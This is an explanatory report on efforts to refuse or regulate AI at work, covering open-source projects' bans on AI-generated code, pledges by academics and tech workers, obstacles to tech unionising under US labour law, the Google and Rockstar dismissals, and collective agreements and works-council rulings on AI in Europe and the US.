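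Libreboot, which replaces the software that starts up a computer, banned all AI-generated contributions until November. It now aims to reduce them and allows exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). The exceptions may make the rule easier to keep, but they also weaken the promise because fewer contributions would break it.

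Members of Codeberg, a non-profit site that hosts code for free, took the opposite approach, voting 358 to 144 to exclude projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI. Sneddon (2026), in *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*, reports that the price of the storage drives Codeberg buys had risen from about €700 to €3,700 each, making throwaway projects expensive to keep. Nobody can measure "mostly" precisely, but Codeberg will also look at other signs, such as whether a project uses far more resources than its number of contributors justifies.

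### What academics promised in 2025

Nine days before the educators' letter, academics in the Netherlands published an *Open Letter* (2025) against the "uncritical adoption" of AI. The signatories mainly demand that universities act, such as by banning AI for student assignments and resisting its introduction into university software, according to one signatory's summary in In the Dark's *On the Uncritical Adoption of “AI” in Academia*. They promise little about their own conduct beyond refusing to condone "uncritical use". A professor could decide after careful thought that a chatbot was useful and use it every day without breaking that promise.

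Vague wording can attract people who disagree about details, but it doesn't attract everyone. *AI Technologies in Academia* is by someone who wanted to sign but got stuck on the opening paragraphs several times. Guest, Suarez and colleagues later set out the case at greater length in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, comparing universities' acceptance of the AI industry's claims with their earlier acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries' logic.

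The educators' letter is much more specific, and its signatories can refuse to use AI for marking, since most lecturers still decide how they mark. Students might notice if a signatory's feedback came from a chatbot. But nobody appears to have checked whether the signatories kept their pledge, and a university could order its staff to use a particular tool.

### Two older promises not to build

In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election, technology workers published the "Never Again" pledge. Over 2,800 people signed, including engineers, designers and executives at companies such as Google and Microsoft. They promised not to help build databases for the US government "to target individuals based on race, religion, or national origin", and to resign if their employers forced them to help.

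There is very little evidence on whether the signatories kept the pledge, and no one seems to have followed up with them. The national register of Muslims that many of them feared was never built, so most probably never had to choose whether to keep it. Immigration enforcement was a harder test. A database of migrants sorts people by legal status, which overlaps with national origin but differs from it, so two signatories could disagree in good faith about whether working on one would break the pledge.

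The Future of Life Institute organised the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. The signatories included DeepMind, its three founders, and Elon Musk. Google, which owns DeepMind, and Musk's company xAI have both since signed agreements with the Pentagon.

An organisation that promised not to "support" the use of autonomous weapons would find it hard to explain a contract that leaves few enforceable limits on them, though these contracts do not prove that any signatory helped to build one. DeepMind also doesn't control what Google sells, so it may never have had the power to keep its promise. The pledge set no penalty for a breach, and outsiders would be unlikely to learn of one because the work takes place on classified networks. The clearest recent example of someone acting on such a principle is Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the Pentagon deal.

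### How the pledges compare

| Pledge | Clear wording? | Can anyone detect a breach? | Cost of a breach | Something to withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Human Authored" mark | Mostly, except on plotting | Not reliably | Damages, if the guild sues | The mark, whose value to readers is unproven |
| "No Gen AI" game seal | Yes | Only through leaks or admissions | Reputation | Very little |
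| Indie Game Awards | Yes | Only through leaks or admissions | The prize | A prize |
| Gentoo, NetBSD and Zig | Yes | Sometimes, during review | Rejection, or a ban from the project | Acceptance of code |
| Educators' letter | Fairly | Occasionally | Reputation | Control over their teaching |
| Dutch academics' letter | No | No | None | Control over their teaching |
| "Never Again" | Yes on religion; less so on immigration | Only if the project becomes public | Reputation | Skilled labour |
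| Autonomous weapons pledge | Disputed at the edges | Hardly ever | Reputation | Scarce skills and advanced models |

The project bans do best because the people who make the rule also control what contributors want. They differ from the other pledges in that the maintainers make the promise and other people bear most of the burden. People who call for a ban also need to control something the project wants. One petition demanded that KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux, exclude generative AI. Mills (2026), in *KDE AI Policy Thread Locked After Outsiders Banned*, reports that a KDE developer said almost none of the signatories had ever contributed to the project. They could stop using KDE, but most had no work to withhold from it.

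### Objections to refusing AI

Strict bans can exclude people who rely on AI to take part. When Maydell expressed doubts about AI-written documentation, Michael Tsirkin, a QEMU developer, replied that AI was "super helpful for non native speakers". Zig lets contributors write in their own language and leaves readers to translate. That helps a programmer who writes better Portuguese than English, but Zig's rules make no exception for one who describes changes aloud to an AI agent because typing hurts her hands.

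Some disabled people resent others arguing on their behalf that opposition to AI is ableist. When NaNoWriMo, an organisation that ran an annual novel-writing challenge, said in 2024 that categorical opposition to AI had ableist undertones, many disabled writers called the statement patronising. A project could address the concern about ableism by approving assistive uses individually, much as NetBSD can approve AI code, but contributors would then have to disclose a disability to strangers.

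Critics also regard these pledges as symbolic. Gloor notes that nobody can escape AI on Linux entirely, because the Linux kernel, the core that all these systems share, is not AI-free. Gentoo's ban covers contributions to Gentoo but not the thousands of outside programs that Gentoo packages. Friedman suspects that authors want a certificate mostly to broadcast an anti-AI stance or because they feel insecure. Petridis (2026) argues in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* that such statements exist to shape social norms. On that view, a ban with gaps can still succeed if it changes what contributors think is acceptable. Debian's vote suggests that the norm has not spread very far.

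The objection that projects which refuse AI will fall behind seems likely to grow. The developers of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, wrote it in Zig. Bun belongs to Anthropic and relies heavily on AI. Its developers keep their own modified copy of Zig, and in 2026 they made Bun compile four times faster. Willison (2026) reports that, because of Zig's ban on AI, they did not plan to offer the improvement to Zig. A core Zig contributor replied that the project would have turned down the change anyway, because it had implications for the language itself.

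The example is therefore weaker than it first looks. But AI agents can now do tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so Zig will presumably have to turn down good code at some point. Cro's case rests partly on most AI contributions being bad, which was Zig's experience up to April 2026. If most became good, Zig would still have a reason to prefer people it can train, but acting on that preference would mean rejecting much more good code. Cro says the project plans to adjust its policy as it learns more.

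## Why have most technology workers not joined, and how do employers resist?

Programmers are less likely to belong to a union than other Americans in the private sector, but only by a few percentage points. Most American cashiers and warehouse workers have no union either, so high salaries and the culture of Silicon Valley can explain only part of the low membership among programmers. Labour law and the risks of organising openly, which affect workers in every industry, account for much of it. Remote work, visas and pay in shares make organising even harder in technology.

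### What organisers ran into

Many of the organisers Sum and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting to know their co-workers. Remote staff could talk without a manager overhearing, but they had no kitchen or corridor where a casual complaint might turn into a longer conversation. One organiser said people were less willing to strike or confront a boss alongside colleagues they never stood "shoulder-to-shoulder" with. Another sat on an organising committee whose members lived in nearly 20 countries, so a small scheduling problem could delay its work by a week.

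Managers could also read or close the channels that staff relied on. During mass layoffs, one company shut down its internal Slack for several weeks after it learned of union activity, and organisers could no longer see who still worked there. An engineer pointed out that managers could use keystroke-logging software to find out who had typed "union". Organisers moved to private apps such as Signal, but strict security put off less technical colleagues and made some people feel that the organisers didn't trust them.

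Layoffs led some workers to organise but scared others away. At one company with two rounds of layoffs, "people were worried that their name would be added to the next list". Another interviewee blamed the industry's belief in individual merit, saying it leads people to treat a layoff as a personal failure and work harder. One organiser wanted to scream "But where are you going to go?" at workers who stayed out because they were already looking for a better job.

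Some unions won recognition and then disappeared. One company offered every employee a buyout after a round of layoffs. The remaining organisers and most of the staff took it, and the union dissolved. This complicates the Alphabet Workers Union's demand that Google offer voluntary exit packages. Such packages are kinder than dismissals, but a union's most committed members may also take them and leave. Elsewhere, owners sold the company and the buyer treated the staff as new hires, so it did not have to recognise their union.

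The study is much better evidence of organisers' experiences than of why their colleagues stayed out. The researchers recruited people through social media, the Tech Workers Coalition's Slack channel, flyers at an organising conference and introductions from other interviewees. They did not set out to interview anyone who had refused to sign a union card, so their account of those people's motives is mostly second-hand. Organisers may find it easier to believe that a colleague was afraid than that she thought the union was a bad idea. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they left out some findings that employers could use to defeat unions.

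### How one person can stop a petition

Fear can keep a campaign small even when most people agree with it. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this problem, in which each person joins a collective action once a certain number of others have joined. He called that number the person's threshold.

Suppose ten employees are considering a petition against keystroke tracking. Ana will sign without waiting for anyone. Ben will sign once he sees one name, Chloe once she sees two, and so on up to the tenth person, who wants to see nine. Ana signs, then Ben, then Chloe, and eventually all ten sign.

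Now suppose Ben has just taken out a mortgage and wants to see two names instead of one before he signs. Ana signs, but nobody will sign second, so the petition stops at one name. The group's average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A manager who saw the two petitions would probably conclude that tracking bothered everyone in the first group and hardly anyone in the second, although nine of the ten people are the same.

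An organiser can get round this with conditional signatures. She asks people privately how many other names they would need, and promises to publish theirs only if she gets that many. Ben needs two others, and the most cautious person needs nine. Once she has all ten promises, she can publish the names together and meet every condition.

Conditional signatures are vulnerable to turnover, though. If the company lays off the person who required four other signatures, the most cautious person no longer has the nine they required and drops out. That leaves too few for the next most cautious person, who also drops out, and this continues until only four people are left.

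| Ten employees | Names on the petition |
| --- | --- |
| Open petition, thresholds from 0 to 9 | 10 |
| Open petition, after Ben's threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Conditional signatures, with Ben's higher threshold | 10 |
| Conditional signatures, after the person with threshold 4 leaves | 4 |

Secret sign-ups make it less risky to be among the first to join. American employees can sign union cards privately, and the National Labor Relations Board checks the cards without showing them to the employer. An organiser can tell workers how many people have signed without naming anyone, but the workers have to believe the count and trust the organiser to keep the list safe.

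Real people also care who has signed, and a respected senior engineer's signature may sway them as much as those of five strangers. But the basic mechanism matches what some organisers told Sum and colleagues. One became more comfortable supporting the union after seeing co-workers do so on Slack. Employers can discourage signing by making it look dangerous, or by keeping people from seeing how many others agree, as Oracle did when it refused a joint letter.

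### Who and what American law leaves out

The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors as well as independent contractors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, reward or direct other employees, among other things. Many technology companies have senior engineers who assign tasks and review colleagues' code without being anyone's formal manager. If the employer can show that these engineers are supervisors, they cannot be part of the bargaining unit, and the employer can generally dismiss them for supporting the union. They may have the most influence over their colleagues, so a dispute over their status can damage a campaign even if the union wins the dispute.

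Colleagues abroad cannot join an American bargaining unit either, but one of Sum and colleagues' interviewees said leaving them out of a campaign had been a "huge error". Managers portrayed the union as hostile to international staff, which contributed to its defeat.

Protests about how customers use a product are harder to defend legally than protests about working conditions, because the National Labor Relations Act protects action for "mutual aid or protection" only when it has some connection to workers' interests as employees. Engineers who object to an army's use of a cloud service have to show that connection, perhaps by arguing that the company is making them take part in something they consider wrong.

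Union recognition would not give technology workers much more say over the product. In 1964, Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart wrote that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control". Decisions about what to make and whom to sell it to are close to that core. A union can raise these subjects, but the company may decline to discuss them.

### When must an employer bargain over AI?

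Where there is a recognised union, the duty to bargain depends on what the company wants to do with AI:

| The company wants to | Must it bargain first? |
| --- | --- |
| Use AI to monitor, score or discipline staff | Generally yes |
| Change pay, hours or workloads because of AI | Yes |
| Replace union members with AI | Over the effects, yes; over the decision itself, it depends |
| Build an AI product or sell it to a particular customer | Generally no |

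Employers have a fairly clear duty to bargain over monitoring. The NLRB held in 1997 that an employer had to bargain before installing hidden cameras at work, and software that monitors people's screens raises much the same issues.

It is harder to say whether employers must bargain over replacing workers with AI, and two Supreme Court cases point in different directions. In 1964 the court held that a company had to bargain before giving its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor, whose employees would do the same work in the same plant. In 1981 it held that a company closing part of its business for economic reasons had to bargain only over the effects on workers, not over the decision itself. A union would argue that using AI is like hiring the contractor, because the same work continues without the original workers. An employer would argue that adopting AI changes how the whole business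 operates.

If a publisher has a chatbot answer the customer emails that ten union members used to answer, the union's comparison looks stronger. If the publisher instead closes its customer service department and sells only through other companies' websites, the employer's comparison looks stronger, even if AI made the change possible.

An AI clause can remove doubt about a union's right to bargain over AI, but a broad management rights clause can waive that right entirely. A union that accepts management's argument for flexibility may therefore end up with fewer rights than it would have had by law without any contract language.

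### A slow and changing labour board

Google's dispute with contractors employed by Accenture shows how long these rights can take to enforce. An NLRB regional director certified their union election in 2023. An employer that wants a court to review such a decision normally has to refuse to bargain and wait for the board to rule against it. The board ruled on 8 April 2026 that Google and Accenture must bargain as joint employers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google can now challenge the ruling in court, so it could be years before it has to bargain with the union.

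Dismissed employees can also wait a long time for their cases to be resolved. In 2019 Google fired several engineers who had been active in protests at the company. Nearly two years later, one of them, Laurence Berland, had reached a private settlement, but a judge was still hearing testimony about others (Fortune, 2021). Prosecutors for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) alleged that Google had fired people for protesting against its work with US Customs and Border Protection and for creating a pop-up message that told colleagues about their labour rights. Google denied wrongdoing. The board cannot hold executives personally liable (Fortune, 2019), and Berland said at the time of the firings that the engineers were "not counting single-handedly on the NLRB".

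The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) could not issue final decisions for most of 2025, because President Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, in January and left it without the three it needs for a quorum. Its regional offices still ran elections and investigated some charges, National Law Review explains. Two new Republican members took office on 7 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026). One of them had told senators that the backlog had reached 500 cases, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

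In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican to the labor board, James Macy, who had represented employers for four decades, and gave the board's only Democrat another term. The Republicans now have enough votes to undo earlier decisions that helped unions, according to *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (Wiessner, 2026).

Employment Law Worldview, a law firm's blog, lists several decisions the board may reconsider. One lets unions organise "micro-units", small groups within a larger workforce. If the board abandoned that rule, a company could more easily insist that a team of 40 engineers vote together with 2,000 colleagues whom the organisers had never met. Another widened the compensation the board can order. A third made it harder for employers to discipline people for misconduct during a protest, such as swearing at a manager.

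Some activists have concluded that they should not focus on labour law. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) calls for organising that goes beyond labour law and "shop floor issues". But people who organise outside the law's protection take on more personal risk, as some Google employees found in 2024.

### Google's dismissals after the Nimbus sit-ins

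That April, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel, rather than AI's effect on their own jobs. Google said it had fired 28 employees for disrupting work, Reuters reported. About 50 people were fired or placed on leave, according to a complaint to the NLRB cited in Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*.

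The two sides disagree about both the facts and the law. The workers call their protest peaceful and non-disruptive. Zelda Montes, who was arrested at one of the protests, said Google was trying "to instill fear in employees".

The workers' case has two weak points, the subject of the protest and its method. The first is presumably why the complaint, quoted in Claims Journal, describes the subject as "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". As for the method, American employers have been able to dismiss workers who seize the workplace in a sit-down strike since 1939, although the law can protect a short and orderly protest on the premises. A worker whom Google dismissed only for standing nearby would have a better case than one who refused to leave an executive's office.

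No ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the dismissals. Protest at Google continued after the dismissals, and over 600 people signed the letter against the Pentagon deal in April 2026. But signing a letter is much safer than occupying an office, and some may have chosen the letter for that reason.

### Rockstar's dismissals and the vote that followed

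On 30 October 2025, Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, dismissed 34 employees in Britain and Canada. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) says 31 of them were its members and that the company was trying to crush a union. Rockstar says they committed gross misconduct by discussing confidential information about its projects on a Discord server. It says hundreds of people could read the server, including journalists and employees of other companies (Hitmarker, *Fired Rockstar staff will not receive pay until legal case is over*). The union says staff used the server to talk about unionising.

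Both could be true, since people who discuss a union may also mention what they are working on. The tribunal therefore has to decide why Rockstar dismissed them. In January 2026 a judge refused to order Rockstar to keep paying the workers until the full hearing, because they had not shown they were likely enough to win. She said Rockstar had not fired some other organisers who used the server. But she also noted that some of those it did fire had posted very little there, according to Carcasole's *UK Judge Denies 31 Fired Rockstar Employees Interim Pay*.

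IWGB Game Workers' *Rockstar suffers legal setback as judge rules against studio in union-busting dispute* (2026) reports that in June the tribunal let the union pursue a further claim that Rockstar had blacklisted people. Blacklisting means keeping or using a list of union members or activists to discriminate against them. kmfm's *Employee fired by GTA developer Rockstar* reports that one dismissed worker told the tribunal in September that they believed staff had been put on a "watch list" after signing a petition about remote working. If colleagues share that belief, they will be slower to sign the next petition, whether or not the list exists.

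The hearing ended on 18 November, after all 23 remaining claimants had given evidence. The judge would not say when she would rule, according to Gamereactor's *While the judge deliberates, 1,600 Rockstar staff are voting on a union* (2026).

Meanwhile, Rockstar's British staff voted by 75 per cent to 25 against the company recognising the union, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, or 1,544 people (MacLeod (2026), in *Rockstar Workers Vote Against Unionizing*). Recognition would have covered pay, overtime and bonuses, and given staff a right to be consulted on the use of AI.

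Fear of signing first does not easily explain this result, because people voted all at once. Almost everyone voted, so low turnout was not hiding a majority of quiet supporters. Many of Rockstar's staff evidently did not want a recognised union, or at least not this one at that time. The timing may have mattered, because Grand Theft Auto VI came out a week before voting closed, and staff who had just finished one of the biggest games ever made had reason to feel proud of the company. They also knew what had happened to 34 of their colleagues, and some may have worried about working under managers who had lost the vote.

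Rockstar's management took a softer line in public than many American employers do. Jennifer Kolbe, the head of publishing, said before the result that if staff wanted a union, "they will have a union". Afterwards she said the result showed support for "direct relationships" between staff and the company. The IWGB can still represent individual members at Rockstar, and it says it will keep campaigning for protections against AI and layoffs.

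### Visas, shares and different opinions about AI

Some workers risk losing their right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which tie that right to an employer. An engineer who loses her job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or make other arrangements, or she has to leave. She has the same legal protection against retaliation as a citizen, but an order to reinstate her three years later would be of little use if she had already moved her family back to India. In Britain, Rockstar sponsored the visas of some of the workers it dismissed. When the judge refused them interim pay, GTA BOOM reported that they could lose the right to remain.

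Pay in shares discourages organising. Employees typically receive their shares over several years, so an engineer who expects $150,000 worth over the next two years may lose them if the company dismisses her. People who already own shares may also worry that a union would lower the share price.

An organiser at one start-up in Sum and colleagues' study said that investment agreements required the company's leaders to confirm that there was no union activity. Investors withdrew funding once the campaign became public, and the company's value fell sharply. The organiser recalled managers telling staff, "If you vote for union, you probably are going to kill the company." This account comes from one person on the losing side, but if it is accurate, the managers' warning had a real basis.

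Workers also want different things from AI. A data analyst in the study had seen interesting work turn into labelling data for systems meant to automate that work, and later learned that hundreds of collaborators in India had lost their jobs. A programmer in the same office might enjoy using an AI agent. Both could support advance notice of layoffs, but they would probably not agree on what to demand about the tools.

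Differences in pay make this worse. One contractor earned a third as much as the person sitting opposite for the same work. A former union organiser asked what solidarity could mean between people in such unequal conditions. A company can exploit these divisions with small concessions, for example by giving its engineers a choice of AI tools while it continues to replace its customer support staff.

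### Does insecurity weaken a union or build one?

Engineers used to win perks and considerable freedom by threatening to leave, which served as a substitute for a union. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), JS Tan argues that this ended because higher interest rates made companies less willing to spend on staff and many executives turned against the progressive politics behind their employees' protests. Tan thinks companies used layoffs, including cuts to diversity staff and AI ethics teams, to "reset the balance of power".

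Tan's claim about executives' motives is hard to test, because a company that wants to save money might cut the same teams. If he is right, the protests of the 2010s led some workers to form unions, as his statistical study suggests, but also made employers more determined to resist.

The loss of individual bargaining power can help organisers recruit. Clarissa Redwine, who wrote a book with Tan on organising in the industry, says organisers in the late 2010s often had to persuade tech employees that they were workers at all, but rarely have to now. Meghan Day, a Google engineer and the treasurer of the Alphabet Workers Union, told The New York Times (2025) that layoffs had shown people "we don't have that much leverage as individuals". More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition that year asking for better severance, and for voluntary buyouts before any layoffs. Tech Policy Press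 reports that the Meta employee who began organising in London saw only two choices, to quit or to do something about the situation.

But according to Redwine, organising fell after 2022 despite job insecurity, and reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, before AI brought a new wave. Organising may have fallen because the early layoffs looked temporary. Workers who expect the job market to recover can keep quiet for a year and then change jobs, but they gain much less by waiting if they think AI will shrink the whole occupation.

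Recruiting workers is also easier than winning concessions. Tan argues in Blanc's *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026) that even a well-supported strike may do a technology company little immediate harm, since many of its engineers are building future products. The New York Times Tech Guild timed its 2024 strike for the presidential election, when the paper's website would be busiest, but nothing major broke. Tan thinks the strike failed to create the pressure the union had counted on. But the guild won its first contract the following month, so the strike may have worked in some other way, perhaps by showing managers that the dispute would continue.

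Some engineers have lost more power than others. Meta's retreat over its "draft" suggested that threatening to leave still works for people whom competitors want, but it works much less well for a junior programmer or a software tester. If the best-placed engineers can get what they want alone, a union has to find its majority among people who need it more but are less able to hurt the company.

Tan and Redwine propose reversing the usual order of a union campaign. Unions commonly organise in secret until they have a majority and save open confrontation for contract negotiations. Redwine thinks winning recognition this way at a huge cloud company would take a decade or more. The two would start with open disputes over specific grievances, well before anyone mentions a union, so that workers can find out which teams have leverage.

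This gives up much of the protection of secret sign-ups. A small win, such as the pauses Meta allowed in its tracking, may persuade more cautious colleagues to join next time, but a defeat can put them off for years, and the people who went first may no longer work at the company.

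## How common are agreements on AI, and do they change what employers do?

Unions publicise their best contracts, so well-known cases such as Politico's are a poor guide to what is typical. Some unions and countries have counted their AI agreements, but the counts measure different things. Most of them also include agreements on software that schedules, ranks or monitors people, which many employers used long before generative AI.

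### The survey behind Europe's 20 per cent

Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working life, reports in *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) that 20 per cent of service-sector unions had a collective agreement that addressed AI and 42 per cent were in talks about it. The figures come from an online survey that Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues ran between May and September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and reported in *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*.

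UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, sent the survey link to member unions in 43 countries, and 148 representatives from 32 countries replied. The two percentages are based on only 90 answers, so 20 per cent is about 18 people and 42 per cent is about 38. The main text gives no response rate, and readers cannot calculate one without knowing how many people received the link. Officials who already cared about AI were probably more likely to answer, which would make both figures too high.

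The 42 per cent also includes discussions that fall short of collective bargaining. One respondent ticked "We bargain on this topic" for tools that no company had yet tried to introduce, because the union was ready to demand a say. Among respondents who explained why their agreements didn't mention AI, 17 said talks had only just begun, 12 said it wasn't necessary yet or they had other priorities, and only seven said the employer had refused to discuss AI.

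Brunnerová and colleagues also classified the contents of 30 agreements that mentioned AI or automated management. Twenty-two dealt with training, and 18 with involving employees or unions when employers introduce new technology. Only three covered the use of AI for monitoring, and only one covered its use in recruitment, work organisation or assessment. The researchers used whatever agreements they could find, half of them from Spain, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But it is plausible that employers agree more readily to training than to limits on surveillance.

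National figures are also hard to compare. Eurofound reports that 110 of 1,773 agreements in Spain regulated the introduction of new technologies in 2023, though fewer may have mentioned AI specifically. In France, researchers found 242 company agreements that mentioned AI, and the share that did so doubled between 2018 and 2023. An agreement that mentions AI does not necessarily restrict its use. For example, Ireland's public service agreement for 2024 to 2026 has a section on AI in which the unions promise to cooperate with its introduction.

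### What American unions have counted

The NewsGuild had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions in July 2026, its president told Axios. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports more than three dozen in May 2025, so the number seems to have roughly doubled in 14 months. Many of the contracts set up a joint union-management committee because the technology keeps changing, according to the NewsGuild.

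The Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, has compiled union clauses on technology from many industries. The compilation is useful to negotiators, but it doesn't show how many workers have such clauses. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Thirty-eight per cent said their contract had at least one provision on electronic monitoring or automated management, and 42 per cent didn't know.

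Notice was the most common provision, at 23 per cent. Respondents could choose several provisions, and the published results do not show how many contracts require only notice. But 38 per cent reported some provision, so at least 15 per cent had something other than notice. Contracts that require only notice therefore make up at most about three-fifths of those with any provision.

These answers reflect what members believe is in their contracts. Fifty-one per cent of members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier reported a provision, compared with 36 per cent of those with a contract from 2024 or 2025. If unions have been adding AI clauses in recent years, one would expect the opposite, so some members may be guessing or thinking of older rules on cameras and vehicle tracking.

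| Group counted | Result | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European service unions, 2023 | 20% of 90 respondents | An agreement that addresses AI or automated management |
| Spanish agreements, 2023 | 110 of 1,773 | Rules on any new technology |
| French company agreements | 242 | Any mention of AI |
| NewsGuild contracts, July 2026 | 85 to 90 | Explicit AI provisions |
| US union members, early 2025 | 38% of 1,634 | A provision on monitoring or automated management, as members recall it |

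### What a works council can stop

American workers who want a say over AI usually need a union contract first. In Germany and France, elected works councils have a say even without a union agreement. An employer that has to consult the council must wait for its opinion, but may then ignore it. German councils also have a right of co-determination over some matters, which means the employer needs either the council's agreement or a decision by a conciliation board.

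One of these matters is technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of meeting minutes that Microsoft's Copilot writes automatically. The minutes record who said what, so a manager could use them to check on people. An employer may also need the council's agreement to use an AI tool that helps choose whom to make redundant, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform the council before using a "high-risk" system at work, but most drafting assistants would not count as high-risk.

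In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a group works council's request to make a global manufacturer of medical technology block ChatGPT. The company had let staff choose to use it for work, through private accounts that they paid for themselves, and had published guidelines on its intranet. Schulke and Papke explain in *Germany* that the court refused mainly because the company couldn't see what employees did in their private accounts and so couldn't use ChatGPT to monitor them. The court treated the guidelines as ordinary instructions about how to do the work, which don't need the council's consent.

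The company could therefore leave ChatGPT available and keep its guidelines. It still had to inform and consult the council about AI, but the council could not get an injunction if the company failed to do so. Schulke and Papke expect the legal assessment to differ if an employer provides company accounts. The ruling thus gives employers a reason to prefer that employees use private accounts, even though employers then have less control over confidential data. Private accounts are already common at work. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), by Germany's trade union federation DGB, reports that over half of employees use AI at work, often unofficially.

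French works councils cannot veto a tool, but they have had some success in delaying one. In January 2024 a company told its council that it planned to introduce several AI applications, and insisted it did not have to consult the council. It opened a consultation that September, after the council sued. But it put the applications into use before the council gave its opinion, and called this a pilot phase.

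On 14 February 2025 the Nanterre court held that the pilot was in fact a first deployment, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*. The company had to suspend the applications until the consultation was over, and Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, says the company was also fined. After the consultation, the company could switch the applications back on even if the council objected. The council gained time and a chance to ask for changes before staff came to depend on the tools.

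Other French courts have followed, though not consistently. In July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered a press group to suspend its generative AI tools until it had consulted staff. This appears to be the ruling against the publisher Infopro Digital that SNJ, a journalists' union, celebrated. Managers there had argued that generative AI was not a new technology. The company faced a penalty of €1,000 for each day it failed to comply, which is small for a large publisher but would add up if managers ignored the court.

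In September 2025 the Paris court ruled that France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, had to consult its works council about a platform that gave all staff access to generative AI, although about 800 people had been using it for months. The company did not have to consult again about an improved version of its existing personnel chatbot. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with CMS, criticises the ruling on the platform. The judge admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how the platform would affect employees, and Loiseau thinks a council should have to identify a foreseeable risk before a court stops a project.

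This objection has some merit, since suspending a tool that hundreds of people already use disrupts their work. But the council depends on the employer for much of the information it needs to identify a risk. In February 2026 the same court took a narrower view, holding that Copilot 365 did not require consultation, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*. A French employer introducing a general assistant therefore cannot be sure whether it has to consult, and some may do so just to avoid a lawsuit. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026), the software company CS Group France paused two new tools while it waited for a court to decide.

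### What would count as an effect?

The withdrawal of a tool is the easiest effect to see. Politico gave up two AI products for good, whereas the French suspensions lasted only as long as the consultations. Even a temporary suspension can change the final product if managers act on what the council tells them. Checking whether this happened would require a comparison of the tool before and after the consultation, which court rulings don't provide.

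Payments and changes to pay systems are also fairly easy to check. In 2019 the British union GMB got the delivery company Hermes to change its automated payment system (which was not generative AI) so that drivers received at least the minimum wage. Drivers could see the difference on their payslips.

It is much harder to show that an agreement saved a job, because nobody can observe how many people the employer would have dismissed without it. McClatchy made large layoffs soon after it accepted limits on replacing staff, but it is not known how many jobs would have been lost without those limits. IG Metall, Germany's metalworkers' union, surveyed works councils at 2,600 companies. Of those that reported on AI's effects, 20 per cent had seen it lead to job cuts and 4 per cent to new jobs. All of these workplaces had a works council, so the results cannot show whether having one helped.

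Rules can also spread to employers that never negotiated them. Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders grew out of an agreement between the government, the main unions and employers' organisations. It requires companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms that affect working conditions operate. The law is probably clearer evidence of union influence than a voluntary policy at a non-union company, which may have been adopted for other reasons. For instance, about half of the German establishments that use generative AI have rules on its use or plan to introduce them, according to Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, but many of those rules may exist to protect company data rather than employees.

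Agreements may also help workers understand the technology better or feel they have some say in it. Members in Hertel-Fernandez's survey who reported contract provisions on monitoring were more likely to report both. Notice clauses were linked to a greater sense of influence, but limits on data collection were not, surprisingly, since limits restrict the employer more. One explanation is that members who follow union affairs closely are more likely both to know about notice clauses and to feel influential.

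### Comparing workplaces with and without representation

Workplaces with employee representatives do not seem to use less AI. Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) found that in Baden-Württemberg, an industrial region of Germany, establishments with a works council used AI more often than those without. Large establishments are more likely both to have a council and to use AI, so size may explain most of the difference. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that works councils generally keep AI out.

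American figures show a similar pattern. In a 2024 survey by Hertel-Fernandez, union members were 33 per cent more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring, and 82 per cent more likely to report that software assigned their schedules or tasks. Union members' employers may use more of these tools, or contracts that require notice may make members more aware of them. It is hard to tell which from workers' own reports.

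International comparisons are no better at isolating a cause. Ninety per cent of American managers told the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that they used software to manage workers. The share was far lower in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. Works councils or similar bodies might explain the gap with the four European countries, but not the one with Japan, which has no comparable system.

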